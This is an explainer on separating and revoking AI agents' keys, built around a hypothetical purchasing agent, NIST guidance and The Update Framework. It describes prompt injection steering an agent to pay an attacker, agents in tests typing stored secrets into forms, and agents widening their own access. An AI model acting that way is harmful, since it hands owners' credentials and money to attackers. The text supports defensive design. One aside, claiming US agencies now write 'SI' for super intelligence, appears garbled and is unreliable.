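# Separating and revoking the keys of AI agents

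## What keys an AI agent holds and how they are compromised

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts on other systems. It may read mail, query a database, change code or pay a bill, and it works out the steps as it goes. Those systems require proof of who is calling and what the caller may do, which the agent supplies with keys and tokens from its owner. Anyone who copies one of those keys, or gets the agent to use it for them, can do whatever the key permits.

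Separation and revocation, two old practices in security engineering, limit what an attacker can gain from an agent's keys. Separation means that the owner gives the agent several keys, each good for one purpose and one level of authority, instead of a single key good for everything. Revocation makes a key or token invalid before it expires. How well either works depends on the kind of key and on how the attacker came to benefit from it.

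### Keys, signatures and tokens

A key is a secret value that lets its holder authenticate (prove who it is), sign, decrypt or issue other credentials. The simplest kind is an API key, a long random string that a program sends with each request to an online service. The service looks up the string in its records and carries out the request if it finds a match. "Credential" is the broader term for anything a service accepts as proof of identity or permission.

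A program can use signatures to prove that it holds a secret without sending it. The program generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it hands out. It computes a signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but producing a valid signature without the private key is not feasible. A certificate ties a public key to a name. An issuer, which is a system that creates credentials and can declare them invalid, signs a statement that the public key belongs to the named holder until a certain date.

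Issuers also make tokens. A token specifies what its holder may do and usually when that permission expires. Its scope is the actions, resources and amounts it permits. The verifier is the service or gateway that checks the token before allowing an action. Many tokens carry the issuer's signature, so a verifier that has the issuer's public key can check them without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the verifier may keep accepting a token after the issuer has declared it invalid.

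A bearer token works for anyone who holds a copy, and an API key behaves the same way. A key-bound token works only together with a signature from a particular private key. The standard known as DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) achieves this in four steps:

1. The agent generates a key pair and sends the public key along when it requests a token.
2. The issuer writes a fingerprint of that public key into the token and signs the whole.
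3. With every request, the agent signs a short note that contains the address it is calling, the time and a one-off serial number. It sends the note together with the token.
4. The verifier checks the issuer's signature on the token, then the agent's signature on the note, then that the key behind the note matches the fingerprint.

A thief who steals the token can't get past step 3 without the private key. Because the thief may find that key in the same folder, some designs keep it in a chip that never releases it.

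Delegation is the passing of some authority from a person or agent to another agent. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegation, lets a person approve limited access for a program. An issuer then gives the program a token, so the program never receives the person's password. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts delegation with impersonation, where the agent acts as if it were the user and the service cannot tell the two apart. Impersonation is common. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people giving agents their personal and company logins as a pattern that has spread quickly. Impersonation complicates accountability, and it also complicates revocation because the owner can cut off the agent only by cutting off the person too.

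### A purchasing agent and what it holds

A hypothetical company runs a purchasing agent that reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, looks up the suppliers in a database, and pays the invoices from an account holding $200,000. The agent can pay up to $500 per invoice and $5,000 a day in total. To compare prices, it starts a sub-agent, a second agent that reports back to it. Together, the agents hold six credentials.

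| Credential | Kind | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Private key with a certificate | The company's issuer, which hands out new tokens in the agent's name |
| Mailbox token | Bearer token | All mail in the purchasing mailbox |
| Database key | API key with no expiry date | Supplier names, prices and bank details |
| Payment key | Private key that signs payment orders | The account |
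| Model key | API key | The language model, at the company's expense |
| Sub-agent's token | Bearer token that the purchasing agent requests and passes on | Prices in the supplier database |

Anyone who holds the identity key can ask the issuer for tokens that open the mailbox, and can ask for a new one whenever a token expires. The key looks harmless because it can't open the mailbox or pay an invoice directly.

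How well the payment limits work depends on where the company enforces them. If the $500 ceiling appears only in the agent's written instructions, a thief who has copied the payment key can sign a single order for $200,000. If the payment service checks the ceiling and the daily total, the same thief can make only ten payments of $500 a day and needs forty days to empty the account.

### How an agent differs from a service account

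Programs held keys long before agents existed. A nightly backup job has a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The job's author knows every action it will take, so the owner can grant those actions and no others. An agent, however, chooses its actions at run time. The purchasing agent may need the delivery calendar on Tuesday because a supplier's email mentions a delay, and nobody foresaw that need on Monday. South notes that granting a flexible agent its permissions in advance is in tension with least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its work requires. Owners may be tempted to grant more access than the agent will probably need.

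An agent also reads text from strangers, which is probably its most important difference from conventional software. A backup job copies a file whatever the file contains. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and a supplier's email as text, so a sentence in the email can work as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Older software has injection bugs too, but its programmers can usually separate data from commands. This is harder with an agent, because its job is to interpret unstructured input. South gives the example of a user who uploads a scanned invoice with a spoken command, where a conventional program would receive a click on a labeled button.

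Agents also act quickly, so the ten payments that make up a day's allowance can go out before anyone opens the log. Backup jobs are fast too, but they repeat one known action, while an agent can try one route after another. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may widen its own access by exploiting vulnerabilities or coming upon orphaned credentials, which are keys that nobody manages any more.

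Finally, agents create sub-agents, each of which needs a credential and may start sub-agents of its own. South lists these chains among the unsolved problems because no clear mechanism narrows the credential's scope at each step. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agent keys that nobody has fully built yet, notes that the ordinary programs an agent launches may also be able to read its keys, though the agent's own safeguards do not observe what those programs do.

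Most of these problems differ only in degree from those of earlier software. NIST treats shared logins, permanent keys and overly broad access as problems that identity management has had for decades. Agents add a new combination, because they have broad permissions, granted because nobody could predict what they would need, and also take in text from people who may want to abuse those permissions.

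### Theft, misuse and a compromised issuer

An attacker can profit from the purchasing agent's keys in three ways, and revoking a single key ends only one of them.

In key theft, the attacker obtains a usable copy of the key. For example, a developer might upload the agent's configuration file to a public code repository, where a stranger finds the database key. The stranger starts querying the supplier database from another continent while the agent keeps working normally. Revoking the database key ends the thief's access once every verifier refuses it, unless the thief has already used it to get other credentials. A stolen identity key is worse than a stolen database key because the thief can use it to obtain other credentials. The owner also has to close the leak, or the replacement key will be stolen the same way.

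In key misuse, the attacker gets the agent to use its key, which never leaves its store. For example, the attacker emails an invoice for $480 with hidden text saying that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent signs a payment order to the attacker's account. The payment service has no reason to reject the order, because the signature is genuine and the amount is within the limit. Key-bound tokens do not help, because the rightful holder makes every signature. Ganesan concedes that even when hardware holds every key, an attacker who controls what the agent reads can still misuse any service the agent has permission to use, and that only narrow permissions limit the damage.

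Revoking the payment key stops the payments, but it does not end the misuse, because the agent still acts on the attacker's text and holds the mailbox token and the database key. If the company issues a new payment key while the attacker's email is still in the mailbox, the payments may resume. The company also has to stop the agent and remove the text.

An attacker who tricks an agent into misusing its keys may also be able to steal them. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests in which Okta, a company that sells identity products, tried to trick agents built on the open-source platform OpenClaw. One agent, asked only to fill in a form for a fictitious business, typed its whole store of passwords, API keys and tokens into a visible field. Another handed over a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to get new access tokens, and warned only afterwards that someone should revoke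 it. These are single cases from an interested party, but they show that an agent that can read its own keys can also give them away. After a prompt injection, the owner therefore cannot assume that the keys are still secret.

A compromised issuer is the worst case. An attacker who controls the company's issuer, or copies the key it uses to sign tokens, can make tokens for any agent with any scope, and every verifier will accept them as genuine. Revoking the purchasing agent's keys doesn't help, because the attacker can make more. The company must replace the issuer's signing key and get every verifier to stop accepting the old one, which invalidates the legitimate tokens along with the forged ones. Even Ganesan's strict design doesn't cover this case, because its threat model excludes a compromised identity provider (the issuer on which a company's logins depend).

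An agent can misuse its keys without an attacker being involved. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions against its operator's policies or controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies count whatever a prompt injection produces as instructed, and so as a different kind of incident. The distinction matters for finding the cause but matters less for the keys, at least where the agent uses only keys its owner gave it. In both kinds of incident, the agent is the rightful holder of a valid credential, and revoking that credential leaves the agent with its other keys.

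### How agents hold credentials today

Much of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that takes requests from the agent and calls a service, such as the supplier database, on the agent's behalf. The server uses its own credential for these calls, so the credential must be stored where the server can read it.

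South recounts that MCP began without any authentication. The protocol added OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, according to *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), an analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits. But many of the services behind MCP servers do not support OAuth, so users still give the server a long-term API key, often by writing it into a configuration file.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security firm Astrix, examines how open-source MCP servers handle credentials. The researchers collected 5,205 code repositories that looked like such servers and had a language model read each one's README file, the page of instructions. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers. Among the servers, 88% required credentials; 53% relied on static keys (API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived and rarely replaced) and 8.5%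 used OAuth.

The method is rough. The model found credentials in 26.4% of servers but could not tell what kind, the sample leaned toward popular repositories, and a README shows what a developer recommends, which may not be what companies do. Even if every unclear case were OAuth, though, OAuth would reach only about 35%, and static keys would still be more common. The figures are a year old, and OAuth adoption may have grown since. OAuth alone also does not solve the problem, because OAuth 2.1 issues bearer tokens by default, as Ganesan points out.

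Keys in configuration files end up in public. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts about 28.65 million new secrets (passwords, keys and tokens written directly into files) in public uploads to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, during 2025. That is 34% more than the year before, but uploads grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per upload fell slightly. The total covers software in general, and fewer than one in a thousand of these secrets bear directly on agents. Those are the 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid.

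The 2,117 is best treated as a minimum, because GitGuardian cannot test every kind of secret automatically, and 46% of the secrets it rates critical fall outside such tests. It also searched only public code, and it finds that private repositories are about six times as likely to contain secrets. GitGuardian points to popular MCP setup guides with instructions to put API keys directly in configuration files as a cause. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* adds that developers copy, adapt and deploy these samples. It also reports that connection strings for PostgreSQL databases made up 14% of the secrets in MCP files, so finding a database key like the purchasing agent's would not be unusual.

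In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had found to be valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked, which means their owners had not revoked them.

GitGuardian and Astrix both sell credential security, and each published its numbers alongside a product. This is a reason to trust their counts more than their descriptions of them, but it doesn't make the counts wrong. The independent account from Trail of Bits describes the same habit of leaving long-lived keys in files.

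### What NIST proposes

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds working examples of security systems. The project would apply existing identity standards such as OAuth to agents, and would cover how to identify an agent, authorize it, link it to the person it acts for and log what it does. It would start with agents inside companies, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it reaches, and leave agents from untrusted sources for later. The result would be a practice guide with example systems built from commercially available technology.

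The concept paper consists mostly of questions, and two of them are close to the purchasing agent's problems: how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and how to limit the impact of a prompt injection once it has happened. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on October 27 with ten tenets. As Biometric Update summarizes them, an agent should have an identity distinct from those of the people it works for, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

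By mid-November 2026 the project was still at an early stage, with a draft project description yet to come. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and NCCoE accepts further feedback on a rolling basis. (US agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) In September, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. A company that deploys a purchasing agent now can follow those guidelines and the ten tenets, but it has to work out for itself how to divide the agent's keys and how to revoke them.

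## Separating keys by purpose

A company that has to divide its AI agent's keys can start from a rule that predates such agents. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (currently Revision 5, May 2020) requires that, in general, "a single key shall be used for only one purpose", such as encryption or making digital signatures.

NIST gives three reasons to use each key for only one purpose. Using one key for two cryptographic processes may weaken one or both of them. A thief can do less damage with a key that has only one use. Different uses can also require keys to be kept for different lengths of time. NIST's example is a private key that both makes signatures and decrypts. The owner should destroy it when its signing period ends, so that nobody can steal it later and forge signatures, but may need to keep it for years afterwards to decrypt old files.

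The rule does allow one key to provide two services through the same operation. A signature shows both who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, so the owner doesn't need a separate key for each service.

The rule may soon become weaker. Revision 6 of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft open for comments until February 2026, changes "shall" to "should". This would turn the requirement into advice, though the three reasons stay the same. NIST's *Key Management* page lists Revision 6 as a draft, so Revision 5 still applies.

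For an agent, "digital signatures" is too broad a category, because it covers both logging in and ordering a payment. Revision 5 also lists 19 narrower key types, which separate private keys that sign data from private keys that authenticate their holder. This list is closer to what an agent's owner needs, because a thief could do different things with each kind of key.

### What a thief gains from each kind of key

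An agent uses an authentication key to log in. The service sends a fresh random string, called a challenge, and the agent signs it with the key. A thief with this key can log in as the agent and do whatever the service permits until the service refuses the key. When the owner retires the key, NIST advises destroying it without archiving a copy. The public half has no further use either, because nobody needs to recheck an old login.

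A thief with a payment-signing key can sign new orders. The theft also casts doubt on old ones, because the thief could have forged anything signed with the key, as NIST warns in its draft. A bank can still trust an order it received on day 1 if the key leaked on day 15, as long as it has held the order the whole time. When a key is retired, its owner destroys the private half but keeps the public half for as long as anyone might need to check an old order. NIST also advises against backing up private signature keys in most cases, because a second copy makes it harder to prove who signed.

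Decryption keys are different. Suppose some suppliers encrypt their invoices so that only the purchasing agent can read them. A thief with the agent's decryption key can read every encrypted invoice they copy, including those from past years. The owner can revoke the key so that suppliers stop using it, but the thief can still read the invoices they have already copied. The owner also can't destroy the key without cutting the company off from its own records. NIST therefore permits archiving it until nobody needs the data. Even after a theft, the draft allows the owner to keep using the key under controlled conditions to read old data, but not to protect new data.

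The agent's activity log also needs a signing key, because an intruder who can rewrite the log can hide what they did. A thief with the log key can sign invented entries or replace true ones. If the company also signs the log with the payment key, a thief who has that key can send a false payment and then sign a log that omits it. When the company retires a log key, it destroys the private half and keeps the public half for as long as anyone may need to verify the log.

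Finally, a revocation key signs the notices that tell verifiers which credentials to refuse. A thief with this key can't log in or pay anyone, but can shut down the company's agents by revoking their valid credentials. The thief may also be able to publish a list that leaves out a stolen key, so that verifiers accept it again. If an issuer signs both certificates and revocation lists with one key, a thief who steals it can forge both, as NIST points out. The private half of a revocation key should be destroyed when the key is retired, like any other private signing key, but verifiers need the public half for as long as they rely on notices signed with it.

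### How a login signature can pass as a payment

NIST warns that one use of a key can weaken another. For example, suppose the purchasing agent signs both logins and payment orders with the same key, and the payment service accepts any order with a valid signature from that key.

1. An attacker runs a price-comparison site where the agent has an account.
2. When the agent logs in, the site sends the text of a payment order for $480 to the attacker's account, in place of a random challenge.
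3. The agent's login software signs the text, as it would sign any challenge.
4. The attacker sends the text and the signature to the payment service, which finds a genuine signature and an amount within the limit, and pays.

The fault is that one service accepts a signature as proof that the signer is the purchasing agent, and another accepts the same signature as authorization to pay an invoice. The attacker exploits this without stealing a key or getting the language model to read malicious instructions.

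If an agent has separate keys for login and payment, a signature made with the login key can't authorize a payment, because the payment service checks signatures against the only key it has on record, the public half of the payment key.

Domain separation, which puts a purpose label inside the signed message, also works. The agent's signing software puts the word "login" in front of every challenge and "payment" in front of every order, and the payment service refuses any message that doesn't begin with "payment". The attacker can put "payment" into the challenge, but the signed text will then begin with "login payment", so the service will refuse it.

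Web Authentication, the standard behind passkeys (key pairs that people use in place of passwords), uses the label "webauthn.create" when a person registers a new passkey and "webauthn.get" when they log in with one. According to a comment in Mozilla's code, published on Searchfox, the label is meant to prevent attackers from substituting one legitimate signature for another.

A label only helps if the verifier checks it. Chromium's *clientDataJSON*, a guide for website developers, tells sites to confirm the label, the challenge and the site's address. Labels also have to be specific enough to distinguish different uses. Dfns, a provider of digital wallets, documents the same label, "webauthn.get", for logging in and for signing actions. The label alone can't distinguish these two uses, but that isn't necessarily a weakness, since the service can also check which challenge it issued.

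Labels don't protect against key theft, because the thief can write any label and sign it. Separate keys protect against both theft and confusion. Labels are still worth using with separate keys, in case someone registers a key with the wrong service.

### Separate keys for each service and environment

An owner can also divide keys by service, so that the key for the supplier database works only there. A case involving Google's API keys shows one risk of instead using a single key scoped to exactly the services the agent needs, though that may seem simpler.

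For more than a decade, Google told developers that API keys for services such as Maps were not secret, and developers put them in public web pages. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, February 2026) reports that the security firm Truffle Security scanned millions of websites and found nearly 3,000 such keys, including some of Google's own, that also gave access to Gemini, Google's AI service. Anyone who copied one could read uploaded files and run up charges on the owner's account.

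In a blog post on the finding, Willison (2026) stresses that a Maps key can be harmless when a developer publishes it, then give access to Gemini once someone turns on Gemini for the same project. According to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*, Google first dismissed the report, then acknowledged it and began to fix the problem.

The Maps key itself did not change when it gained access to Gemini. A key's scope is stored in the service's records, and whoever controls those records can widen it without the key's holder noticing. Creating a second key for Gemini would not have been enough, because the Maps key would still have worked with Gemini. Separation requires each service to reject the others' keys. LMG Security's *Google Gemini Changed the Rules* advises companies to keep AI experiments in separate projects or accounts, away from projects with public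 keys.

A shared key causes problems even if its scope never changes. Suppose the purchasing company uses one API key for the supplier database and the language model, with permission for nothing else. The agent sends that key to the model provider with every request, so an intruder at the provider can copy it and query the supplier database. If the company revokes the key, the agent loses both services. And if the database log shows a stranger using the key, the company can't tell which service leaked it. Separate keys solve all three problems. W3C's *Web Authentication* standard already takes this approach for people's logins by tying each credential to a single service.

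Each key still needs a limited scope within its service. If a thief steals the payment key, only the payment limits reduce what the thief can do with it, no matter how many other keys the agent has.

The same reasoning applies to environments, the separate copies of a system that a company uses for testing and for real work (production). Developers often give more people access to a test system and watch it less closely. If a test key also opens the production database, a thief only has to break into the test system to reach it. Limiting a key's scope doesn't help much if the scope lists only actions, since "read supplier records" is the same permission in both places. The production database has to reject test keys, which also prevents an agent under test from paying a real invoice by accident.

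### How designs for agents divide their keys

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, still only a design, keeps the keys away from the agent. A separate program, the authenticator, holds them in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. A person first signs a mandate listing what the agent may do and until when. The design has four kinds of key.

| Key | Who holds it | What it is for | How long it lasts |
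|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The person, as a passkey | Signing mandates and approving risky actions | Long-lived |
| Identity key | The authenticator | Identifying the authenticator | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The authenticator, with one key for each agent and service | Signing the agent's requests to that service | On a local machine, until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key; in the cloud, one task |
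| Evidence key | The authenticator | Signing the activity log | One period, after which a new key replaces it |

The evidence key is forward-secure, meaning that a thief who copies today's key can't use it to forge entries for earlier periods.

The agent credential key combines separation by service with labels. Each signature covers the name and address of the service, the challenge and the requested action. The software that runs the agent takes the address from the live connection, so the language model can't choose it. In the payment example, the agent would sign a message that named the price-comparison site, and the payment service would reject it.

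Within one service, however, the same credential key serves several purposes. It signs the login challenge and the action together, and the service then issues an access token bound to that key. A thief who could use the payment service's credential key could therefore do everything the mandate permits there, from viewing the balance to sending money, except for actions that need a person's approval. The design also has no revocation key and relies on the service, an administrator or the company's identity provider to revoke a credential.

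*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, January 2026) divides keys by function. In this architecture, a person gives an agent limited authority through a signed document called a delegation grant. Signing keys create credentials, grants and proofs, and verification keys check them. Revocation keys maintain the registries of what is no longer valid. Delegation keys tie each grant to the two parties so that nobody else can use it.

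The four types of key are less separate than their names suggest. Verification keys are public, so a thief gains nothing by copying one, though an attacker who could replace one would be dangerous. A holder still uses the same type of signing key to prove to a verifier that it controls its key, much like answering a login challenge, and to grant authority to others. The separate revocation key does improve on the Agent Authenticator, because a thief with a signing key can't alter the registry. Saavedra Martinez's stated reason for isolating the revocation key is privacy, to keep observers from linking transactions, but isolating it also improves security.

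Saavedra Martinez built a prototype, but its tests provide little evidence about separating keys by purpose. The setup script creates key pairs for each kind of party (issuers, holders, delegates and the verifier), not for each function. The five test scenarios cover two credential formats, delegation from a person to an agent, invalid requests, and a simulated blockchain record. Every check passed in a further batch of 1,200 requests. None of the tests checked what an attacker could access after stealing one kind of key.

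*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) divides keys in a third way, by cryptographic operation. The agent and the program that holds the keys each have a registered signing key. They use single-use keys to agree on a shared secret, then derive from it a key that encrypts the access token for one session. A thief who obtains the session's encryption key can read that session's token but can't sign with the agent's long-term key.

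Dividing keys by service probably matters most for a purchasing agent, since a stolen key then gives access to only one system. Ganesan's design does this best. A company could add a separate revocation key, as in Saavedra Martinez's design. However, nobody has tested how well these divisions work after a key is stolen, so the case for either rests on reasoning.

### The cost of having more keys

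More keys mean more to record, replace and revoke, and GitGuardian's retest of old leaked secrets showed that owners already lose track of the keys they have. NIST concedes that the cost of replacing a very large number of keys can be "painfully high", and that changing keys often may even expose them where people distribute them by hand.

A shared key isn't easier to protect than separate keys, because it has to be present everywhere it is used. Suppose an agent sends API keys to six services, and each service has an independent 2% chance per year of leaking what it receives. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 11%, whether the services share one key or each have their own. With a shared key, a leak opens all six services, while with separate keys it usually opens only one. Separate keys add entries to the company's records, but the number of places where a key could leak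 stays about the same.

Each key needs an inventory entry. NIST included inventory management in Revision 5 and put more emphasis on protecting the information that goes with each key. For the purchasing agent, each entry should record the key's purpose, service, environment, storage place and expiry date, and the person responsible for revoking it. The record of a key's purpose needs protection because anyone who can change it may be able to get the key accepted for another use.

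An owner can store less by keeping one master key and computing the others from it with a one-way function. A thief can't use a stolen computed key to work out the master key or the other computed keys, but one who steals the master key can compute them all, so the owner again has one key that opens everything. Keeping separate keys in one configuration file has a similar flaw, since anyone who steals the file gets every key in it.

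A company that still manages keys by hand should probably start by splitting the few that can move money or create other credentials. The rest can wait until the company has an inventory of its keys and software that issues and replaces them automatically.

### The purchasing agent's keys by purpose

The single-purpose rule keeps the purchasing agent's six existing credentials and adds four keys: one for encrypted invoices, one for the test database, one for the activity log and one for revocations. The company's security team holds the revocation key, because an agent that held it could revoke others' credentials.

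| Credential | Its one purpose | What a thief gains | On retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Authenticating to the company's issuer | New tokens in the agent's name | Destroy |
| Mailbox token | Reading the purchasing mailbox | All mail in it, except the contents of encrypted invoices | Revoke and delete |
| Invoice decryption key | Decrypting suppliers' invoices | The contents of any encrypted invoice the thief can copy, old or new | Archive until nobody needs the invoices |
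| Production database key | Reading supplier records | Supplier names, prices and bank details | Revoke and delete |
| Test database key | Reading invented records | Invented records | Revoke and delete |
| Payment key | Signing payment orders | Payments up to the limits that the payment service checks | Destroy the private half, keep the public half |
| Model key | Calling the language model | Use of the model at the company's expense | Revoke and delete |
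| Sub-agent's token | Looking up prices | Prices in the supplier database | Revoke and delete |
| Log key | Signing the activity log | The ability to forge log entries | Destroy the private half, keep the public half |
| Revocation key | Signing revocation notices | The ability to shut down agents and perhaps to hide a stolen key | Destroy the private half, keep the public half while its notices are in force |

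## Separating keys by level of authority

Even when each credential has only one purpose, some are far more useful to a thief than others. The purchasing agent's test database key gives access only to invented records, while its identity key can be used to obtain new tokens, including the one for the mailbox. The company therefore also has to rank the keys by authority and protect the most powerful ones most carefully.

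For the ranking, a key that can issue other keys counts as holding everything it can issue:

authority of a key = what it permits directly + the authority of every credential its holder can create or obtain with it

By this rule the identity key ranks above the mailbox token, and the key the issuer uses to sign tokens ranks above both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how to evaluate and run such agents, also counts what an agent can do indirectly. An agent that can't delete a backup directly may still be able to assume a backup administrator's role, edit an access policy, fetch an administrator's stored token, or ask an unrestricted helper service to delete it. An inventory that lists only the tools in the agent's instructions will miss these routes.

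### Four levels of keys

The purchasing company could arrange its keys in four levels. The lifetimes below are illustrative.

| Key | Holder | Frequency of use | Lifetime | What it can create | What can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Three directors, each with a separate key on a device that never goes online | Once or twice a year | Five years | Certificates for the issuing key and the revocation keys | A new list of root keys, signed by two directors |
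| Issuing key | The company's issuer, in a chip that never releases it | Hundreds of times a day | One year | Agent certificates and task credentials | The root key, or an emergency revocation key |
| Agent identity key | A separate program that signs on the agent's behalf | A few times an hour | One month | Nothing itself, but the issuer gives its holder task credentials | The ordinary revocation key |
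| Task credential | The agent or a sub-agent | With every request | Minutes or hours | At most a narrower credential for a sub-agent | The ordinary revocation key |

Keys with more authority are used less often and are less exposed to the text the agent reads. A supplier's email can directly steer the agent into using a task credential, but it can affect the identity key only through the requests the agent makes. The issuer accepts requests in a fixed format and never reads the email, and the directors' devices receive nothing from the agent.

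The reasoning behind this order predates AI agents. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) defines the risk of a key as the probability that someone compromises it multiplied by the resulting impact. According to the paper, nobody can measure either factor well. An owner can still make the keys with the largest impact less likely to be compromised, mainly by keeping them off networked machines.

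The most powerful key lasts longest. Samuel and colleagues recommend long lifetimes for top-level keys because renewal requires using the root keys, and each use exposes them. A task credential is already exposed all day, so a short lifetime adds little exposure and limits how long a thief can use a copy.

Some of the purchasing agent's credentials don't fit neatly into this hierarchy. The company can turn the payment key into a task credential if its issuer certifies a new key for each batch of invoices and the payment service accepts these keys. But the model key comes from an outside provider and has no expiry date. The provider's website probably lets an administrator create more model keys. If so, the administrator's login is in effect another root key, and the company should protect it like one.

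### The Update Framework

The best-developed precedent for this hierarchy comes from software updates. A computer that updates itself downloads a file and runs it, so anyone who steals the key that signs updates can take over every computer that trusts that key. In August 2008, an intruder broke into a server that Fedora, a version of Linux, used to sign its software. Fedora sent out a new key, but it had to sign the package containing that key with the old one, which the intruder might have had. At about the same time, an intruder at Red Hat, another Linux distributor, got the company's system to sign malicious software, though Red Hat believes the key itself never left its hardware.

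Samuel and colleagues count the Red Hat case as a key compromise too, because an updater can't distinguish a thief with the key from an intruder who can get anything signed. They designed The Update Framework (TUF) so that an update system could survive the compromise of some of its keys. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

- Root keys sign a list of the public keys that computers should trust for all four roles.
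- Targets keys sign a list of the files that computers may install, with a fingerprint of each file.
- Snapshot keys sign a list of the current versions of all the targets lists, of which there can be thousands.
- Timestamp keys sign a short-lived note that identifies the newest snapshot.

The Update Framework's specification has each computer check these in order:

1. The computer looks for a newer root list and checks its signatures against both the list it already trusts and the new one.
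2. It downloads the timestamp note and checks the signature and expiry date.
3. It downloads the snapshot and checks its signature, its expiry date and that it is the one the note identifies.
4. It downloads the targets list and checks its signature, its expiry date and that its version matches the snapshot.
5. It downloads the file and compares the fingerprint with the one in the targets list.

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker gains by compromising each role, assuming that the attacker can also answer the computer's requests for updates. (Their paper calls the snapshot role "release".)

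| Compromised roles | Can the attacker install malicious software? | Can the attacker hide new updates? | Can the attacker mix files from different dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root list expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root list expires | Yes |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root list expires | Yes |
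| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The targets row understates the risk of stolen targets keys. A thief with only those keys can't install anything, because the snapshot and timestamp would not match the forged list. But many projects run both of those roles automatically on a server, so an intruder on that server controls both and needs only the targets keys to install software on users' computers.

TUF therefore prohibits online keys, which software uses automatically, in any role that decides what a computer may install. The specification advises keeping the snapshot key offline, but The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions* permits an online one so that projects can publish continuously. This difference matters little, because an attacker with both the snapshot and timestamp keys still can't install malicious software, as the table above shows.

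The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. In a prototype for PyPI, the public library of Python software, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 packages its own role, so a thief with one developer's key could sign only that developer's package. The snapshot grew to about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed. Python's existing tool, which had no security, downloaded 446 kilobytes on each run. Uptane, a standard for updating the software in vehicles, later adopted the same four roles.

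### What an agent's owner can borrow from TUF

The purchasing company can't apply TUF's rule about online keys directly. Its issuing key must be online because agents need new task credentials at any hour, but an attacker who controls that key could issue a credential for payments of any size.

The company can separate the decision about what the agent may do from the confirmation that the permission is still current. Two managers sign a statement offline saying that the agent may pay invoices of up to $500 each. The issuer then makes task credentials that refer to the statement, and the payment service checks both. Someone who steals the issuing key can still make payments that the statement allows but can't raise the limit. The statement corresponds to TUF's targets list, and the task credential corresponds roughly to its timestamp.

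The mandate in Ganesan's design works similarly, as long as the services enforce it themselves. If they trust any token with the issuer's signature, the thief can ignore the mandate.

### Thresholds

A threshold is the minimum number of keys that must sign before a verifier accepts a statement. The purchasing company's three directors each hold a root key, and at least two of them must sign. Each director who signs adds an ordinary signature, and the verifier counts the valid ones, so this doesn't require special cryptography.

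If the keys are A, B and C, a thief who copies A has only one of the two signatures needed, so the agents are unaffected. The directors can use B and C to sign a new root list without A. If a director loses B instead, A and C are enough to replace it. If both happen at once, the directors can still recover with A and C, provided the thief only copied A. If the thief took the only device that held A, the directors have only C and can't recover.

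A thief who steals two keys controls the root. If two keys are lost, nobody can sign a new root list, and the company has to install new root keys on every verifier by hand. In general, a threshold of *t* out of *n* keys survives *t* − 1 thefts or *n* − *t* losses. Samuel and colleagues suggest a minimum of two out of two for small projects, which survives one theft but no losses. A threshold of three out of five survives two thefts or two losses.

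Suppose each of the three root keys has an independent 2% chance of being stolen each year. The chance that a thief gets at least two of them in a year is about 0.12%, compared with 2% for a single root key. The chance that at least one is stolen rises to about 6% because there are more keys to steal, so the company should expect to respond to thefts more often, even though a serious compromise is less likely.

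This calculation fails if the keys aren't independent. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together have the security of a single key, and recommend using separate systems and different passwords. Three directors who keep their devices in the same office safe gain little from having separate keys. A threshold also doesn't help if all three sign whatever the security team sends them without reading it.

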